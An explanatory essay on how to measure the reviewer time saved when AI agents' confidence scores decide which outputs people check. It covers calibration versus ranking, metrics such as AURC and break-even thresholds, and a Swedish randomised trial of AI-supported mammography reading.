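# Measuring how much calibrated escalation saves human reviewer time

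## What escalation and calibration mean, and whose time is at stake

Calibrated escalation divides work between an AI system and the people who check it. The system estimates how likely each of its outputs is to be right, and a rule uses those estimates to decide which outputs a person checks before anyone relies on them. The rest go through unread. The hope is that reviewers will spend their time on the outputs that contain errors, and so need less time to keep errors at a given level. It is hard to measure whether this happens, partly because "time saved" has several meanings and partly because an estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still be no use for choosing what to check.

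The practice matters most where people run AI agents with little supervision. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing a bug or launching an experiment. In October 2026, each OpenAI researcher ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, and two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026). OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), counts a workday as eight hours, so each researcher's agents did roughly 46 hours of work per day, too much for anyone to read in full.

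People can't safely ignore agents' work. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks on their own when the work would take a human two to four hours, and 35% when it would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. In the six months before the September report, more than half of even the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

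By mid-afternoon, one such researcher's six agents might have produced three code changes, a question about which dataset to use, a request for permission to delete a directory and a report of a finished experiment. Escalation means passing an output, action or question like these to a person for a decision. The escalation policy is the rule for choosing which ones to pass on, such as every deletion, every tenth code change, or anything for which the agent's stated confidence is below 85%. The review budget is how much the researcher can review, measured in items or hours.

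A thorough check can take a lot of reviewer time. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that each had six days to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. The paper's original authors reviewed and rejected both results, and the team behind the essay then spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs to find out why the agents had failed. Routine checking would need far less time, but a quick look at the finished papers would not have explained the failures.

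Reviewers also miss errors. The reviewer catch rate is the chance that a reviewer notices the error in a wrong item, and it depends on how long they look. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI drafts, assumes that each extra minute of review catches less than the one before and that some errors survive any amount of review. An escaped error, one still present when the work is used, may therefore have been missed in review. A policy that ignores this will overrate human review. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, builds the human expert's own error rate into the decision to hand a case over.

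### Calibration and ranking quality

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be correct. Ranking quality is a separate property. It is how well a score puts wrong outputs ahead of right ones in the review queue, whatever numbers it uses.

Suppose two agents each deliver 100 code changes, 80 of them correct. Agent A states 80% confidence on every change. Agent B states 99% on eighty changes, of which 76 are correct, and 90% on the other twenty, of which only 4 are correct. A is perfectly calibrated and B is badly overconfident. If a reviewer has time to check only twenty changes, they can choose B's twenty 90% changes, which contain 16 of its 20 errors. A's confidence is the same for every change, so it doesn't help the reviewer choose, and twenty changes picked at random contain four errors on average.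 Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about any forecaster that always states its overall success rate.

Replacing B's 99% with 95% and its 90% with 20% would make B calibrated too. But the same twenty changes would still be at the bottom, so the reviewer would read them and find the same 16 errors. This holds for any strictly increasing rescaling. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that if the scores stay in the same order, the same set is accepted without review at a given budget, with the same error rate. Temperature scaling is a standard repair that divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, it reduced calibration error considerably but left the distance from a perfect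 ordering about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, reduced that distance the most.

Some repairs do change the order of items, and some of these changes are useful. A repair that sorts scores into a few bins creates ties, so the choice among tied items becomes random. Temperature scaling can reorder items slightly when there are many possible answers. Suppose one item has 60% on its top answer and 40% on a single rival, while another has 62% on its top answer and the rest spread evenly over 38 rivals. A temperature of 2 reverses their order by turning the 60% into 55% and the 62% into 17%.

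Calibration can change how tasks are ranked if each kind of task is corrected separately, but not if a single rescaling is applied to everything. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on both monitoring jobs and serving code, but its true success rates are near OpenAI's 79% and 25%. Separate corrections would lower its confidence on serving code far more, moving that work to the front of the queue. Rabanser and Papernot point to a result showing that, in the limit, confidence calibrated within a rich enough collection of subgroups is equivalent to an accurate forecast of the system's own errors.

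Going from separating right and wrong outputs to calibration is easier than the reverse. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that a score that separates right from wrong outputs perfectly can be used to build confidences with no more measured calibration error than the original had.

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the confidence figure itself. Suppose a person reviews every change with a confidence below 85%. Agent B's original figures are all above that line, so the reviewer sees none of its changes and all 20 errors get through. After the repair, the reviewer sees the 20 worst changes. Agent A, calibrated from the start, sends all 100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent is itself the reviewer. A team lets it block any code change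 in which it reports a bug with more than 85% confidence, then finds that the warnings it gives with 90% confidence are right 55% of the time. By then, dozens of sound changes have stalled.

Setting the review budget also requires calibrated confidences. B's original confidences imply fewer than three errors in the hundred changes, which would hardly justify an afternoon of review. The repaired ones imply 20, which is the correct number. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the sensible cut-off for review is a probability of error that changes with the workload, so a score that only ranks drafts can't be used to apply it. In one of their illustrations, a reviewer should check any draft with more than about an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the cut-off rises to about 33%.

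A reviewer who sees "99%" confidence beside a change may check it less carefully than one who sees "60%". The stated confidence would then affect the share of errors reviewers catch as well as which items they review.

Agents seem to be improving faster on calibration than on ranking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues asked 15 models to rate their own confidence after finishing tasks from two benchmarks, one for simulated customer service and one for general assistant work. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Ranking had generally improved in customer service but not in the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This suggests that an 80% confidence rating from a newer agent deserves more trust than one from an older agent, but the newer agent's user may be no better able to pick out the bad outputs.

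On long tasks, a person often ends up reviewing a whole run of many steps. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the run. If two steps both succeed on heads and fail on tails, 50% confidence in each is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the run, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step instead needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds. In their experiments with four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

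### Minutes of review, hours in the queue, and total labour

"Time saved" can refer to the minutes a person actively spends on review, the hours an item waits before anyone gets to it, or all the labour the item consumes, including fixing errors that surface later. These measures can move in opposite directions, as one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked cases shows.

How much time AI saves depends on which time is measured. In the example, a team takes an hour on average to do a task by hand. With AI, it spends half an hour checking a draft instead, but in 15% of cases an error gets past the check and needs repair work, which takes about two hours and twenty minutes each time. Active work up to approval falls from 60 minutes to 30, but total labour falls only to 51 minutes. If tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, the model's formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes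 before the team starts on a task, up from 33 minutes when it did everything by hand.

Waits get longer because delay in a queue depends on how much job lengths vary as well as on their average, and one long repair holds up every job behind it. The effect reverses above roughly three tasks every four hours, because the manual team is then so near its limit that the lower average job length with AI matters more. At nine tasks every ten hours, the formula gives a wait of about five hours by hand and three with AI. These inputs are illustrative and were not measured in a workplace, so the example shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

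The three quantities also tend to affect different people. Active review takes the reviewer's time. Waiting delays whoever needs the result, but an agent sitting idle until someone answers its question takes none of the reviewer's attention. Repair may be done weeks later by a colleague who never saw the original output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that apparently finished agent work can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. A study that measures time only until approval will count the time spent on that correction as saved.

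### Saved compared with what

Measuring a saving also requires a baseline. If each review of agent B's changes takes ten minutes and the reviewer catches every error in the changes they review, escalating the twenty changes with the lowest confidence takes 200 minutes of review and leaves 4 errors uncaught.

Reviewing everything would take 1,000 minutes. Escalation takes 200, so it saves 800 minutes but misses 4 errors. Reviewing a random sample of twenty would also take 200 minutes and catch 4 errors on average, so escalation saves no time over random review but catches 12 more errors. Catching 16 errors by random review would take about eighty reviews, or 800 minutes, so escalation saves about 600 minutes for the same number of errors caught. Compared with reviewing nothing, escalation adds 200 minutes of work, and it saves time overall only if repairing the 16 errors later would have taken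 more than 200 minutes, an average of 12.5 minutes each.

Using full review as the baseline gives the largest estimate of time saved, and it is the natural comparison where rules already require a person to check every item. It is unrealistic for the researcher with 46 hours of agent work a day, who without escalation would have skimmed a few outputs and let the rest go. Bartolucci and Vivo instead compare AI with manual work, which tests whether the AI helps but not whether reviewers are checking the right items.

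None of these baselines isolates the effect of calibration. That requires comparing the same agent with and without its confidences repaired, and the result depends on the escalation policy. Repairing B's confidences has no benefit under a fixed budget of twenty reviews, but under the 85% rule it adds 200 minutes of reviewer time and prevents 16 errors.

There are several kinds of evidence. A randomised trial in breast cancer screening compares two ways of organising human reading. Meta, Vercel and Anthropic have changed which code or agent actions need a person's approval in their own products and operations. These changes show escalation in practice, but usually without a control group. Benchmarks test whether agents ask for help at the right moment, but simulated people answer them, so it is easier to count questions than to measure human time. Other experiments change the confidence or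 error rate that a reviewer is told, and come closest to separating the effect of the number from the effect of the system behind it.

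## Metrics for judging an escalation policy, worked on one batch of outputs

Suppose a team's agents deliver 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewing one output takes 12 minutes, reviewers catch the error in 80% of the wrong outputs they read, and the team has 40 hours for review, enough for 200 outputs. A real team would have to estimate the number of errors and the catch rate, but assuming both values here lets us calculate every metric exactly.

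If the team picks 200 outputs at random, they contain 20 errors on average and reviewers catch 16 of them, or 0.4 per reviewer hour. Suppose the team instead reviews the 200 outputs in which the agents state the least confidence, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers then catch 56, or 1.4 per hour. Of the 44 errors that escape, 30 are in outputs nobody read, and reviewers missed the other 14.

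| Outputs reviewed | Reviewer hours | Wrong outputs among them | Errors caught | Escaped errors | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 40 | 20 | 16 | 84 | 0.4 |
| 200 least confident | 40 | 70 | 56 | 44 | 1.4 |
| 700 at random | 140 | 70 | 56 | 44 | 0.4 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.4 |

Errors caught per reviewer hour is easy to calculate from a review log, but it favours small budgets. If a team read only its 20 most doubtful outputs and all of them were wrong, it might catch 16 of those errors in four hours. Its rate would be ten times that of random review, yet 84 errors would remain, as many as after 40 hours of random review.

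### Accuracy of the unread outputs and of the whole batch

The team that reviews the 200 least confident outputs accepts the other 800 unread, so its coverage is 80%. Of those 800, 770 are right, so its selective accuracy is 96.25%. If the team picked the 200 at random, selective accuracy would be 90%, the same as the agents' accuracy before review.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes ways to test software that reads invoices and bank statements, and warns that selective accuracy means little without coverage. If the 200 most confident outputs contain two errors, the team can report 99% selective accuracy by accepting just those, but reviewers would need 160 hours to check the other 800.

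Selective accuracy also leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for use, include both kinds of output in one formula:

accuracy of all work = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy after review

After review, 186 of the 200 escalated outputs (93%) are correct, so accuracy for the whole batch is 0.80 × 96.25% + 0.20 × 93% = 95.6%. The reviewed outputs still have a higher error rate (7%) than the unreviewed ones (3.75%), because far more of them were wrong before review. These figures also assume that reviewers fix every error they notice and never spoil a correct output. Lonkar recommends counting spoiled outputs separately. If reviewers wrongly changed 5% of the 130 correct outputs they read, they would add six or seven errors.

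The formula can distinguish between agents with nearly equal accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted which answers were wrong. If each review took 12 minutes, the difference would be about 19 hours per 1,000 cases. The calculation assumes a success rate for the reviewers, so it estimates how many cases people would have to read but doesn't measure how long they would take.

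Because so much depends on that assumption, Chatrath and colleagues also suggest reporting the lowest reviewer catch rate that still meets the target. If the batch of 1,000 has to be 95% accurate, at most 50 errors can remain. The unread outputs contain 30, so reviewers must catch at least 50 of the 70 errors in the outputs they read, or about 71%. A team working from a sample would need a somewhat higher rate to allow for chance.

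### Time saved at matched escapes

When one policy takes less time and another catches more errors, we can compare them by how much review time each needs to let the same number of errors escape. To catch 56 errors by random review, the team would have to read 700 outputs, which takes 140 hours. Reviewing by confidence also catches 56 but takes 40 hours, so it saves 100 hours.

Researchers who screen papers for literature reviews have long used almost the same measure, called work saved over sampling. It is the share of papers that a ranking lets people skip, minus the share they could have skipped by reading at random until they had found as many relevant papers. In the batch, where errors take the place of relevant papers, it is 80% − 30% = 50%, which is 500 reviews, or again 100 hours. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) applies the measure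 to a language model. It orders the papers by the model's verdicts and confidence, and simulates a person who reads down the list until they have found 95% of the relevant ones.

*Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) describes two drawbacks. One is that the largest possible saving depends on how rare the relevant items are, which here are the errors. A perfect ranking of this batch would put all 100 errors first, so a reviewer would find 70 of them in 14 hours and save 126 hours. If 300 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, finding 70% of them would save at most 98 hours. Savings from batches with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

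The other drawback is that the measure counts items without accounting for how long each takes to review. Low-confidence outputs may well be longer or stranger than the rest. If each of the 200 takes 20 minutes, reviewing them takes about 67 hours and the saving falls from 100 hours to about 73. (This assumes the whole batch still averages 12 minutes, so the other 800 take 10 minutes each and random review still needs 140 hours.) A study that counted reviews would still report 500 reviews saved. A team with only 40 hours would get through 120 of its 200 escalated outputs.

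The errors in escalated outputs may also be harder to spot. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the 200 least confident outputs, which are the ones escalated, and 80% in the others. They then catch 42 errors in 40 hours of reviewing the escalated outputs. Reviewers who pick outputs at random also encounter some of the harder errors and need about 127 hours to catch 42, so escalation saves about 87 hours at matched escapes.

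*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs that people review. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so they would catch between 47 and 62 of the 70 errors in the escalated outputs. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. The paper also suggests reusing past cases that experts have re-examined with plenty of time, and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch under their normal workload.

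### The risk–coverage curve

The figures so far describe one budget, while a risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every budget. The team can draw one for the batch by ordering the outputs by confidence and dividing them into five groups of 200. In this example, the groups contain 70, 16, 8, 4 and 2 errors, from least to most confident, spread evenly within each group. If the team accepts only the most confident group, selective risk is 1%. It rises to 1.5% when the team accepts 400 outputs, 2.3% at 600, 3.75% at 800 and 10% at all 1,000.

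The area under this curve, or AURC, summarises it in one number. With c for coverage and r(c) for selective risk at that coverage:

r(c) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

A lower AURC is better. A random ordering has a selective risk of 10% at any coverage, so its AURC is 10%. Ordering by confidence gives an AURC of about 2.9%.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued for AURC in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* because measures of ranking quality alone can reward a worse system. They took an image classifier that was right 95.3% of the time and turned its 300 least confident correct answers into errors, which lowered its accuracy to 92.3%. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, rose from 93.7% to 98.1% because the new errors were all at the bottom of the confidence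 ranking. AURC, which also depends on the number of errors, got worse by 38%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, express AURC as the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by ln(1/u), where u is the share of outputs with higher confidence than the wrong one. This weight grows without limit as u approaches zero. In a batch of 1,000, an error in the most confident output counts about 33 times as much as an error in the 800th.

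The reason is that AURC includes coverages at which the team accepts very few outputs. If the most confident output is the only error among the top ten, selective risk is 100% when the team accepts one output and 10% when it accepts ten. Accepting only ten would leave the team with the other 990 to review.

As a replacement, Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the size of the whole batch at every coverage:

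generalised risk = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs in the batch

The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the average share of the batch that is both wrong and accepted. It is about 2.0% when the batch is ordered by confidence, compared with 5% when the order is random. An error in the most confident output now counts about five times as much as an error in the 800th most confident.

Switching from AURC to AUGRC can change which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and the top three methods differed between the two metrics on five of them. In one case, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking was rated higher under AURC because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly have penalised methods for mistakes in the test data.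 I find the objection to AURC convincing for comparing methods in general, but a team that accepts only its few most confident outputs has good reason to care about those errors.

### Why an area says little about one budget

Neither area shows which score to use when the team has 40 hours for review. Suppose the team could also run each agent several times and escalate the outputs on which the runs disagree most. When outputs are ranked by this disagreement score, the first 200 contain 60 errors, the next 200 contain 36 and the 200 after that contain the last 4.

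| Outputs reviewed | Reviewer hours | Wrong outputs among them, by confidence | Wrong outputs among them, by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 400 | 80 | 86 | 96 |
| 600 | 120 | 94 | 100 |
| 800 | 160 | 98 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Disagreement has better AURC (2.2% against 2.9%), AUGRC (1.9% against 2.0%) and AUROC (85% against 83%) than confidence. But with 40 hours of review, the team catches 56 errors using confidence and 48 using disagreement. It would need about 51 hours to catch 56 using disagreement. The two scores catch equally many errors at 60 hours, and beyond that disagreement catches more until both have found nearly all of them.

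Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that AURC is the expected selective risk if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random, but a team with a fixed budget has already picked its coverage. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods, and suggest using only part of the area when some coverages are irrelevant. For choosing a policy at 40 hours, the relevant number is how many errors are in the 200 outputs the team would read.

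### When a review is worth its time

If the team can change its budget, it needs to know when one more review is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, k the catch rate, t the review time, and L the time it costs to deal with an error that escapes. Accepting the output unread costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs t, plus p × (1 − k) × L for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

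p × k × L > t, or equivalently p > t ÷ (k × L)

Each review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. If each escaped error counts as 600 minutes lost, reviewing a group saves time when its error rate is above 12 ÷ (0.8 × 600) = 2.5%. The five groups have error rates of 35%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, so the team should review the first three. That takes 120 hours and catches about 75 errors. Adding ten hours for each of the 25 or so that escape brings the total to 368 hours, compared with 480 hours if the team stops after 200 reviews and 400 if it reviews everything.

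The same rule works with errors caught per reviewer hour. Each error caught saves ten hours, so reviewing saves time overall as long as reviewers catch more than 0.1 errors an hour. They catch 1.4 an hour in the first group, then 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04 in the next four. The average over all the reviews done so far would be misleading, because it is still 0.49 an hour after 800 reviews, although the last 200 took more time than they saved.

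If fixing a caught error also takes time, the team subtracts that time from L, because it spends that time only on errors it catches. At 30 minutes per fix, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 2.6%. Lonkar derives a similar rule, assuming that a reviewed item has a fixed probability of still being wrong, whatever its risk before review. If that probability is 2%, the threshold becomes 2% + 12 ÷ 600 = 4%. Lonkar's assumption fits a reviewer who redoes the work from scratch and makes their own mistakes, whereas the 2.5% figure fits one who looks for errors in the agent's work.

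Calibration matters under the threshold rule. Suppose the agents report half their true error probabilities. The third group now appears to have a 2% error rate, below the threshold, so the team reviews 400 outputs instead of 600. This saves 40 hours of review, but about six more errors escape and lead to 64 hours of extra work later. The team loses 24 hours overall, though anyone who timed only the reviews would record a 40-hour saving. If the agents instead reported double their true error probabilities, the team would review 800 outputs and lose only 8 hours overall. Under a fixed budget of 200 reviews, neither mistake would change the result.

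A team might prefer to set a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage instead of putting a price on escaped errors. Franc and colleagues proved that in all three cases the best policy is to accept outputs whose error probability is below some cut-off and review those above it. If the team does set a price but its agents' confidence isn't calibrated, it can check a sample of outputs to find the stated confidence at which 2.5% are wrong.

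Checking such a sample takes reviewer time too. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in some class of outputs is below 2.5%, the team would need to check 119 outputs, which takes about 24 hours, and find no errors. This number comes from a standard formula that Lonkar gives. If the true error rate were 1%, the team would have only a 30% chance of finding no errors, and would usually have to check more. Outputs from the same agent on similar tasks may also share mistakes, in which case 119 is too few.

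### When errors have different costs

An escalation policy needs more than one threshold if some errors are much worse than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They treated missing a warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as being as bad as three. A reviewer who never makes mistakes should then check a prediction of safe water if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of warm water only if the chance is above 33%.

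They also trained a separate estimator to predict the model's errors from six kinds of signal. It ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But its cost was higher, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day against 0.416, and it sent 44% of days to a reviewer instead of 31%. The estimator had only 1,195 training examples, about 8% of them errors, and wasn't accurate enough at separating risks just above the 1% threshold from those just below it.

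Yu and colleagues show that, with a fixed budget, the team should review the cases with the largest expected saving, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. When review times also vary, it makes sense to rank cases by expected saving per minute of review. Reviewing an output that has a 30% chance of error and takes an hour to check saves 144 minutes on average, or 2.4 per minute. Reviewing one that has a 10% chance of error and takes six minutes saves 48, or 8 per minute, so it should usually come first. To make this comparison, the team needs to know that the first output is three times as likely to be wrong as the second.

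### Break-even reviewer accuracy

Escalation can make results worse if the reviewers are less reliable than the agent. Yu and colleagues prove that escalating a set of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that set. In their river data, the model was right on about 93% of the cases it would escalate. When they varied the reviewer's accuracy, escalation began to help between 90% and 95%, as expected.

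In the batch of 1,000, the agents are right on 130 of the 200 least confident outputs, so a reviewer who makes each decision afresh must be right more than 65% of the time to improve on them. For 200 outputs chosen at random, the reviewer would have to be right more than 90% of the time. Better ranking therefore makes less skilled reviewers useful, as long as the outputs that are hard for the agents aren't equally hard for the reviewers. If a review takes 12 minutes and avoiding an error saves 600, the review must raise the chance of a correct result by at least 2 percentage points to be worth the time, so the break-even accuracy for the 200 least confident outputs is 67%.

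### Break-even defect cost

All these calculations need a value for the harm an escaped error does, which teams often don't know. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) avoids choosing one by reporting two measured quantities together. Time saved is the fraction by which AI reduces people's working time, and excess escaped defects is the share of finished work containing an error when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. After handover, an auditor checks work done with and without AI, not knowing which is which.

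If AI saves time without adding defects, there is no trade-off. If it adds defects, the break-even defect cost is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The break-even is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if an escaped defect takes less than ten hours to deal with.

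The same calculation can compare two review policies. Compared with reviewing everything, reviewing the 200 least confident outputs saves 160 hours and lets 24 more errors escape, so it breaks even if each escaped error loses the team 400 minutes. Reviewing the 600 least confident saves 80 hours and lets about five more errors escape, so it breaks even at 1,000 minutes per error. If an escaped error loses the team 600 minutes, reviewing 600 outputs is the best of the three policies, and reviewing everything is better than reviewing only 200. Reviewing the 200 least confident outputs takes as long as reviewing 200 random ones but lets fewer errors escape, so it is better however much time an escaped error loses.

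Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on each output, which the threshold rule treats as fixed. In the model, a reviewer who keeps looking for an error finds it in five minutes on average and fixes it in ten, and an escaped error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the error rate is half that, they will spend about 3.6 minutes less on each output, but the extra escaped errors will raise the total loss by 1.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of the true one appears to save 12 minutes but actually loses 33. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only 7. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, but the minutes here come from assumed values.

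The model also implies that a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets errors through at the same rate whether the agent is good or bad, as long as checking is worthwhile at all. When the agent improves, the whole benefit is that the reviewer spends less time checking. If a study finds no change in escaped errors after a switch to a better agent, the switch may still have saved reviewer time.

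### The cost of keeping other work waiting

A 12-minute review can cost more than 12 minutes if other outputs are waiting for the same reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait when work arrives at random and one person or team handles it in turn:

average wait = λ × E[T²] ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

Here λ is the number of outputs arriving per hour, T is the review time in hours, and E means the average. The product λ × E[T] is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If the 200 escalated outputs arrived at random over 40 hours, that share would be 100% and the queue would tend to grow without limit. The 40-hour budget is enough for a batch that is already complete, but a steady stream requires some spare reviewer time.

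Suppose the reviewer has 50 hours, so four outputs arrive per hour and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is then 24 minutes. If every review took 13 minutes instead of 12, the average wait would rise to 42 minutes. If the standard deviation of review times were as large as their average, the average wait would double from 24 minutes to 48.

At 80% busy, the formula implies that each extra minute of review adds about 12 minutes of waiting across the queue. If nobody needs the outputs until next week, the waiting doesn't matter and the threshold stays at 2.5%. If a minute of waiting counts a tenth as much as a minute of the reviewer's time, each minute of review counts as 2.2 minutes and the threshold rises to 5.5%. With the same weighting, the threshold would be 2.9% for a reviewer who is busy half the time and about 15% for one who is busy 90% of the time.

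A higher threshold sends fewer outputs to the reviewer, which shortens the queue and makes each review quicker again. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore solve for the threshold and the congestion together. A team can do roughly the same by trial and error, raising the threshold when the queue grows and lowering it when the reviewer has time to spare. It should keep counting escaped errors, since a shorter queue may only mean that people are checking less.

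## A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) let software decide which mammograms needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The researchers counted the readings and the cancers diagnosed after a clear result.

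### One reader or two

A standard examination consists of two X-ray views of each breast. In the region's usual double reading, one radiologist reads the images, then a second reads them and can see the first one's assessment. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening...*, report how the scores turned out for the AI group's share of the first 80,000 women:

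| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| No score (software failure) | 2 | 306 | 0 | 0 |

The 7% of examinations with the top score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found.

The radiologists could see the score in their list of cases and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

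The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the reading. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. The score therefore affected both the number of people who read an examination and how they read it.

### Fewer readings and more cancers found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...*, give the results for all the women in the trial:

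| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the double-reading group and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings in the AI group, compared with 2.4 in the double-reading group.

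Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to the new procedure. A computer assigned each examination to a group after the images had been taken, and before each session the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read. In a larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. The software rated 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal, but only 53% of those in the comparison group, so the researchers had to adjust for the difference statistically. A Danish study, *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared the year before clinics adopted a similar system with the year after. Its results could also reflect other changes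 between those years, and the clinics raised the cut-off for single reading partway through the second year.

### Cancers that surfaced later

Reducing the number of readings would not be worthwhile if screening missed more cancers, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The follow-up covered every woman, regardless of her score or how many radiologists had read her images.

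Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The difference could easily be due to chance, though news coverage such as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* presented it as a benefit of AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly passed. The evidence is firmer that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large rise in interval cancers. This is close to a measurement of time saved at matched escapes, except that it counts readings instead of time.

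Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of errors, because some grow only after the screening and no radiologist could have seen them. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. At that rate, the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group would include only 19 to 28 clear misses, too few for even this trial to detect a modest change in their number.

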